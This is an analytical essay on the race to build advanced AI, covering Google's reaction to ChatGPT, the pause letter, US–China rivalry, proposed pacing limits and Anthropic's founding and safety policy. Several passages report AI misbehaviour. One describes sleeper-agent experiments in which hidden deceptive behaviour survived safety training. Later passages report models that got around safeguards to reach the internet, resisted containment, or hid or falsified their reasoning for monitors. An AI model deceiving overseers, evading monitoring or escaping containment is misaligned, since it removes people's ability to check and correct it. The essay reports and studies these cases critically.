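At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether they had missed an opportunity. According to Gizmodo, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean answered that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products, while a small start-up had little to lose. Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* points to a less flattering explanation, that a chatbot could take business from Google's search advertising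 because a person who gets one direct answer has less reason to look at a page of links and ads.

Both explanations are plausible, and they are hard to separate because either would explain why Google waited. Executives would rather talk about responsibility than about advertising. Later events suggest that Google's caution depended on having no serious competitor.

Google's management declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, according to a New York Times story relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Pichai changed the work of numerous groups, and 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reports that teams moved to new AI prototypes and products ahead of a conference expected in May. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that the company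 also asked its two founders for help. Fortune (2023) quotes an internal memo telling one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT," which is unusually direct evidence that a rival changed a company's conduct.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Mollman (2023) reports that workers questioned CEO Sundar Pichai about the company's plans the next month, after a "demoralizing" demonstration of Bard. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) describes how, by April, Pichai was emphasizing the technology's flaws on television.

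The advertisement's cost to Alphabet supports Google's claim that it had more to lose than a start-up. But between November and February, chatbots had not become much more reliable, while waiting had become riskier for Google. Google behaved roughly as the leading team does in the model, taking extra care while its lead seemed safe and less once a rival came close. It still showed some caution, calling Bard an experiment and at first admitting users from a waiting list. The dangers were also false or offensive answers, which are far milder than the disasters Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

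In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, in charge. DeepMind had spent years seeking independence from Google, but it now had to help build Gemini, Google's competitor to GPT-4.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft introduced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance," an unusually plain admission that he wanted to provoke a competitor. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and within days it had told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Such behavior appeared mostly in long conversations, so Microsoft limited them to five questions. Longer testing before release might well have revealed the problem.

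Later that month, Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Somebody posted the parameters online about a week later. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, with few restrictions on commercial use. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little revenue while putting pressure on companies that did.

Musk and OpenAI's other founders had wanted it to be a counterweight to Google. In March 2023, Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, as a counterweight to OpenAI, and he announced it in July.

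### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" and called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Musk, who had registered xAI about two weeks before it was published.

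No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. In April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have, for its own reasons, done part of what the letter asked.

The letter's limit would have been hard to enforce because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so nobody outside the company could tell which training runs were larger. The limit was also set at the level of the leading model, so OpenAI alone would have had to stop and lose its lead. Other laboratories could have kept working until they matched GPT-4, and they had little reason to stop sooner.

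### Six possible starting points

People have dated the race to several different events. The table applies the three conditions to each.

| Event | Did the rivals seek the same end? | Did they think that coming first mattered? | Did they change their conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of Geoffrey Hinton's company, 2012 | Yes, the researchers; only DeepMind wanted AGI | Yes, for hiring | Yes, they outbid one another |
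| Sale of DeepMind, 2014 | Only partly: Google and Facebook wanted talent and products | Musk did, for AGI | Yes, in their offers |
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Yes, AGI | Yes, Musk above all | Yes: a new laboratory, and counteroffers from DeepMind |
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 2019 | Only partly: Microsoft wanted products | Microsoft feared falling further behind Google | Yes, it invested $1 billion |
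| GPT-3, 2020 | Increasingly, large language models | Opinions differed | Yes in research, hardly in products |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes, assistants and search; for some, AGI | Yes, for customers | Yes, within weeks and across the industry |

If changed conduct is enough, the race began with the 2012 auction. But by that standard, every auction is a race.

If the goal has to be AGI, then 2015 is the best date, because OpenAI's founding is the first event in the table that meets all three conditions for that goal. The race was lopsided, because OpenAI's founders watched DeepMind closely, but there is little evidence that DeepMind changed its research in response. It continued with its own projects, first Go and then proteins.

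The race began later if we date it by spending. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 without Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft paid because it feared Google. GPT-3 then led other laboratories to build larger models, such as DeepMind's Gopher and, in April 2022, Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Yet Google published a paper about PaLM and did not turn it into a public chatbot, which suggests that it did not think it was in a race to market.

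ChatGPT's release is the strongest candidate for the start of the race if the changes have to be large and widespread. Within eight months, Google had reorganized its research, Microsoft had rebuilt Bing, Meta had given away its models and Musk had founded a company. But Google was alarmed about search, which is evidence of a race for customers, and a company can compete for customers without caring about AGI.

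The most convincing account is that two races merged. A small race toward AGI began in December 2015 between two laboratories that few people had heard of. A much larger race for customers began in November 2022. The two became hard to tell apart in April 2023, when Google put the man who had founded DeepMind to build AGI in charge of its product models. Since then, the same models and spending have served both purposes.

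### The United States and China

At least one government also thinks it is in a race with another. In July 2017, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race began with this plan. The article also recounts a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project." He reportedly said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

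On October 7, 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the US government restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with a version of its H100 chip that exchanged data with other chips more slowly to stay within the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on these chips. The government banned the sale of that version to China too in October 2023.

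American officials believed that coming first mattered, and they acted on that belief. According to Transformer, many of President Biden's advisers thought after ChatGPT that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. Several of President Trump's advisers have rejected the idea that AGI is near. They see the same opponent, but they define victory as having the rest of the world use American chips and software.

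It is much less clear that China's government has the same goal. Its AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for its national strategy, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore paths to general AI. The government also has not concentrated the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would probably require. Companies such as DeepSeek do say they want AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. By the three conditions, the two countries are racing for technological leadership, but perhaps only one of their governments is committed to a race toward AGI.

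#### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race is risky in itself. Both this talk and an actual race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. The talk can also become self-fulfilling. If officials in one country believe another is racing, they speed up, and officials in the other country take this as proof that they must do the same. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed looking for ways to describe AI development that encourage cooperation.

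Some later events fit their argument. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan would make life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules, according to Transformer. Opponents of California's proposed safety law of 2024 warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." But this evidence is an anecdote and a slogan, and the Transformer article isn't an independent test of the theory because it draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

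One reply is that talk of a race describes something real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that it reflected actual changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's stated ambitions. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in several fields within months, and would presumably have tried whatever American politicians said.

Supporters of the chip controls can also argue that China's present lack of interest in AGI may not last, and that a country that had relaxed might regret it if China's leaders changed their minds. But the controls give those leaders a reason to change their minds. The controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips, which probably changed China's conduct more than any speech did. Talk of a race seems to have had its largest effect through policies like these.

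Experts disagree about how dangerous the rivalry itself is. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that discuss whether the greatest risks come from the race or from the uncertain period before AGI. Its contributors think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and one alternative they propose is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

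#### Would China overtake a slower United States?

Fear of China is also the usual reason given for not slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow those companies closely. If the American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too, though by less.

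Giving up computing power also costs less time than it might seem. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth in training compute each year, a developer that halved its compute would fall back by:

log 2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

That would use up most of the apparent lead but less than half of the larger one. The estimate of 13 to 14 months is speculative, because nobody has seen Chinese developers work without American models to follow. But ChinaTalk's conclusion is more careful than the common assumption that China would continue at its present speed and take the lead.

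### Can rivals slow down together?

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after one of them got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. On November 30, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

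These delays are short given how fast the work is moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to internal data and staff, found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The six-week delay is about 12% of a year and applies only to pretraining.

#### OpenAI's proposal

A shared limit needs a shared measure. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which depends directly on the loss:

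perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If he was using natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of almost exactly 2, which means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

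Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a general principle eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman still defended commercial competition, which they said gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but they argued that without common rules, careful laboratories would fall behind. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

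Loss per token is also hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose that a model gives the right word a probability of 1 in 16. If the word is one token, the loss is 2.77. If it is two tokens with a probability of 1 in 4 each, the average loss per token is 1.39, although the model has predicted the word equally well. Comparing loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character on the same test text would mostly solve this problem.

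#### Kaplan's answer for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, lead author on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper, later co-founded Anthropic and is its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed Pachocki's figures on December 4 and published Anthropic's own. But he thought loss alone would make a poor limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers he used. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

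| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes two further objections from Kaplan. First, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Second, if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

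He would add measures of a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Training compute would not be an adequate substitute either, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements", so the two men disagree less than the exchange suggests. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who belong to neither company, also think that perplexity is incomplete and open to cheating. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They also worry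 that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so that any company that broke the agreement could advance very quickly. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

#### What the race model implies for an agreement

An agreement on safety could in principle make everyone safer without changing who wins. In the earlier example, if both teams take every precaution, A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.5. A still wins, and there is no disaster. But B could then win by secretly lowering its safety to just under 0.7, so A will keep the agreement only if it can check on B.

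In the same model, teams that know one another's capabilities often take greater risks, which is a reason for concern about companies publishing their loss curves. That result holds when the teams have no agreement. An agreement requires this kind of information, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust needed to reach one. METR's review shows that a company can let outsiders in, although Anthropic removed much from the published report because the material might have helped competitors go faster.

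So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down alone, for their own reasons and for weeks at a time. A real test would come if one of them reached an agreed limit first and had to wait while the other caught up.

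## Whether people who feared AGI hastened it

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who both asked for a slower pace in the fall of 2026, run two of the companies that set it. Neither is new to worrying. In February 2015, three months before he proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016. Critics have long accused people like them of bringing on the thing they feared. The charge needs three claims:

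1. The founders and funders of the leading laboratories acted partly from fear of AGI.
2. Their laboratories advanced AI decisively.
3. Without those laboratories, the same advances would have come later.

If all three are true, people who feared AGI hastened it, or at least progress toward it. That alone doesn't settle whether hastening it did any harm.

### Who was afraid

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was worried about AI from the start. In a 2011 interview, he ranked it as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He was also DeepMind's link to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligent AI but soon came to think that such a machine would probably be deadly.

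According to Millicosm's *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history, Legg took Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Peter Thiel. The introduction to Thiel may not have been essential, since he had helped start the conference and gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel also seems to have invested in DeepMind because the idea was unfashionable, not because it frightened him. The charge applies better to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who invested in DeepMind, and later led Anthropic's first funding round, because he was worried about AI.

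At OpenAI, Musk feared that Google would control AGI. Altman's 2015 post drew on *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops many of Yudkowsky's arguments. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He also said that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) overstates this remark, reporting that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize.

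The compliment was also a dig, because Yudkowsky wanted everyone to stop. Altman is a good source on why he started OpenAI, but a much weaker one on who did the most to hasten AGI. Ilya Sutskever or the inventors of the transformer would be more obvious choices.

People who feared AI also didn't always work on it out of fear. Mallaby recounts that Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he kept doing research that he expected governments to use to terrorize people. Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet." Hassabis wanted to understand nature, and several of OpenAI's founders were thinking about money by 2017. The biggest funders, Google and Microsoft, mainly wanted better products. So the first claim holds for several founders and for much of the early funding, but not for most of the later funding.

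### What these laboratories did first

| Advance | Who did it first | Did founders or early funders fear AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Winning ImageNet with a deep network, 2012 | University of Toronto | No |
| Learning Atari games from the screen, 2013 | DeepMind | Yes |
| The transformer, 2017 | Google | No |
| Broad measurements of how error falls with scale, 2017 | Baidu | No |
| Pretraining a transformer on ordinary text, 2018 | OpenAI | Yes |
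| A large conversational transformer (Meena), January 2020 | Google, which did not release it | No |
| A language model with over 100 billion parameters, 2020 | OpenAI | Yes |
| A chatbot that the general public took up, 2022 | OpenAI | Yes |
| A widely used reasoning model, 2024 | OpenAI | Yes |

Other people developed most of the parts that went into OpenAI's models. OpenAI contributed by making them much larger than anyone else had and then releasing the result to the public.

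Some of the people who trained GPT-3 were among the most worried about AGI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that several of its founders developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then, partly because of those results, led the effort to train GPT-3. Safety research also produced the training method that made ChatGPT usable. It is hard to deny that these laboratories were decisive for scaling and public release, though not for the underlying ideas.

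### What would have happened anyway

Chips would have become cheaper without OpenAI, but this explains less than one might expect. At Epoch AI's estimates, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year, while the compute for frontier models has grown fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the growth that comes from cheaper computing is:

log 1.4 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.21

The other four-fifths came from spending more, and somebody had to decide to do that.

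A rough calculation shows how much the decision mattered. Suppose that after GPT-3, in May 2020, nobody had been willing to spend more on a training run than OpenAI had just spent. By March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, cheaper chips would have raised the compute that this budget could buy to:

3.15 × 10²³ × 1.4^2.8 ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 26 times as much. But better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Together with cheaper chips, they would have closed the gap in:

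log 26 ÷ log (2.8 × 1.4) ≈ 2.4 years

On these assumptions, a model as good as GPT-4 would have arrived in the summer of 2025. Google would surely have raised its budget at some point, which would have made the date earlier. But some of the better algorithms came from these same laboratories and from large experiments that a fixed budget would have ruled out, and losing them would have made it later. The estimate also assumes that GPT-3 would still have been built.

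#### Google without a rival

Google had the technology it needed but lacked a reason to hurry. It had invented the transformer, it designed its own AI chips, and it had its chatbot Meena four months before OpenAI presented GPT-3. The Millicosm review notes that language models were never as central to Google's or DeepMind's strategy as they were to OpenAI's, and Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. Without a competitor, Google might have kept its chatbot unreleased for years while using the same technology in its search engine.

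Google's later models are poor evidence on this point. PaLM shows that Google could build a very large language model in 2022, but by then GPT-3 had shown everyone that such models were worth building. After 2020, almost no laboratory's work on language models was independent of OpenAI.

#### China without a leader to follow

The same problem affects the Chinese evidence, even though Baidu published research on scaling two years before OpenAI's researchers worked out their scaling laws. DeepSeek and Moonshot have come within months of the frontier by closely following American companies. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be more than a year behind if they could not do this, which suggests that they would not have led the way in 2020. Neither company existed then, and China's government was not pushing for AGI.

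Without the people who feared AGI, a delay of one to three years seems more plausible than no delay or a delay of decades. The ingredients were available, and many companies had the money. But few people with large budgets believed in scaling before GPT-3, and several of those who did feared AGI.

#### Was hastening it a mistake?

Altman has a defense that accepts the charge of hastening AGI. In the same 2023 exchange, he wrote that the safest combination was probably for AGI to come soon and for progress to be gradual after that. The idea is that if researchers had waited while chips kept improving, a later project could have used all the accumulated hardware at once and jumped ahead. Starting early would put the hardware to use as it improved and give society time to adjust.

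This argument is less persuasive because the supply of chips depended on demand from the laboratories. Developers have since paid for huge numbers of chips and data centers that would not otherwise exist. Progress also does not look gradual. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

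### How Anthropic began

OpenAI was founded on the argument that an existing laboratory needed a more careful rival, and Anthropic was founded on the same argument about OpenAI. Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work, left in December 2020. The Decoder reports that he emerged a few months later as a co-founder of Anthropic, alongside Amodei and his sister Daniela. All seven co-founders came from OpenAI, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. They said they wanted to build a company around safety from the beginning. OpenAI declined to comment to Vox.

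Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Mallaby writes that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. If he is right, Anthropic's restraint may have achieved little, because the existence of a second safety-minded lab still helped to start the race for customers.

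### The case for building what you fear

Anthropic's case begins with the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. In 2023 it cited the scaling laws and the fact that training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. This is good evidence that AI could advance quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have done so without Anthropic's founders, because they had discovered some of those laws and built the model that convinced the rest of the industry.

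By 2021, though, GPT-3 existed, Microsoft was paying for its successors, and Anthropic's founders could not undo any of this by staying out of the race. The premise therefore justifies starting Anthropic much better than it excuses what the founders had done at OpenAI.

#### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It compared the problem to chess, where a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

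In 2023, for example, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was training a version of Claude to appear to be an ordinary assistant while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. With a Vox reporter present, he told colleagues he wanted to find out whether the usual training with human feedback would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan warned him not to assume the training would fail. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published similar experiments in which hidden behaviors often survived standard safety training, and were most persistent in the largest models.

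That finding supports the need for large models, but not for the largest ones. The models in the study were comparable to early versions of Claude, which newer models had already surpassed. Since the best open-weight models are usually three to ten months behind the frontier, a laboratory that only wanted to study dangerous behavior could do much of its work without leading the race.

Anthropic argued in 2023 that too much caution would leave careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier, and that safety research also has to reach real products quickly. It acknowledged that research meant to make AI safe might speed up dangerous technology. Its arguments give a reason to stay close to the frontier, but advancing it needs a separate one.

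#### The race to the top

Amodei offers that argument, which he calls a race to the top. A developer that behaves responsibly and still succeeds shows that others can do the same, and competition for staff and customers pushes them to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. After a few had done so, he says, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

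He concedes that the strategy works best for the leader and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead several times, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

Critics doubt that a company can keep this balance. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, who would all have strong reasons to speed up. Matuschak also objects that it doesn't explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's story about recruits is an answer to the second complaint. To address the first, Anthropic created a trust with power over its board, but the trust does not remove the pressure from customers, or from shareholders after the company went public in November.

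*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more specific accusation, that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only second-best models. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, followed by models that it described as advancing the frontier, and in December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 leads the field. The 2023 essay contains no promise to hold back. But according to the essay, Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models was smaller, which sounds as if the company meant to follow.

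### Did other companies copy Anthropic's safety policy?

The best test of the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. It required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and to pause development if it could not provide them.

OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks, which they consider a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments deserve some of the credit, because 16 companies promised them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such policies. Still, Anthropic's framework came first, and the others resemble it closely enough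 that the other companies probably copied it.

When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy in February, it said that the rules had forced it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025, and that some competitors had built similar ones. It also admitted that its models had not crossed its thresholds at the clear moments it had expected, which were supposed to persuade governments and competitors to act. The models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, there are stronger models to test.

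#### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The same review announced a new version of the policy, without the commitment to pause. Measures that Anthropic had presented as its own obligations, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Kaplan told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

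Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. From its second version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025, so companies can copy escape clauses as well as safeguards. Anthropic's new policy instead starts with looser requirements, which the company will tighten if others tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

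The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be ruinously expensive. The new rules require a public report on risk every three to six months that gives Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. They also commit Anthropic to try to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to think it better than a promise nobody would keep, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciates the honesty but concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing a model.

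This fits the simple model of a race, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A company gives up little by publishing a framework and a bit more by using filters. It might lose its position by pausing, and the commitment to pause was the part of the policy that Anthropic could not get others to adopt and did not keep itself.

Events later in 2026 fit Amodei's theory somewhat better. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said that OpenAI would do so too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders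 Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI was quick to match a fairly demanding promise, though letting evaluators in is still much easier than stopping.

### The employees' doubts in 2026

Some of the people who joined these companies to make AI safe no longer think this is working. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026).

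*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. These models have been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain in tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another debate is whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and several employees fear that executives will put profits first.

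The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a large majority or a vocal minority. But the account is consistent with the companies' public statements, and employees who own shares have little financial reason to exaggerate the danger.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, because the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if doing so has downsides. The company had already delayed pretraining its next model. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

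Anthropic anticipated a situation like this in 2023. Its essay described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system more capable than people, and said the company's job would then be to sound the alarm. Anthropic warned that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic one until it had good evidence otherwise. Amodei still believes that safe AI is possible, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His more pessimistic employees evidently think there is already evidence that safe AI isn't possible, or that Anthropic shouldn't wait for such evidence.

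### How much an earlier delay was worth

Defenders and critics of these laboratories mostly agree that the founders feared AGI and that the laboratories' work mattered. They disagree about whether others would have built the same systems nearly as soon. If others would have, a careful developer hastens the systems only slightly by taking part, so even a modest improvement in its rivals' behavior is a gain. Otherwise, that improvement has to outweigh the time lost because the systems arrived sooner.

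Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. The rise in spending after GPT-3 may have taken away about that much time. He would reply that the lost years were much less useful, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers about dangerous ones. He likens studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. But in 2017 researchers in his own field used a simulated robot to learn how to train models from human judgments, and in its 2023 essay Anthropic defended its work on the models of that time as urgent safety research. Governments could have used the years as well. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it wrote that governments had acted slowly on AI safety while models advanced rapidly.
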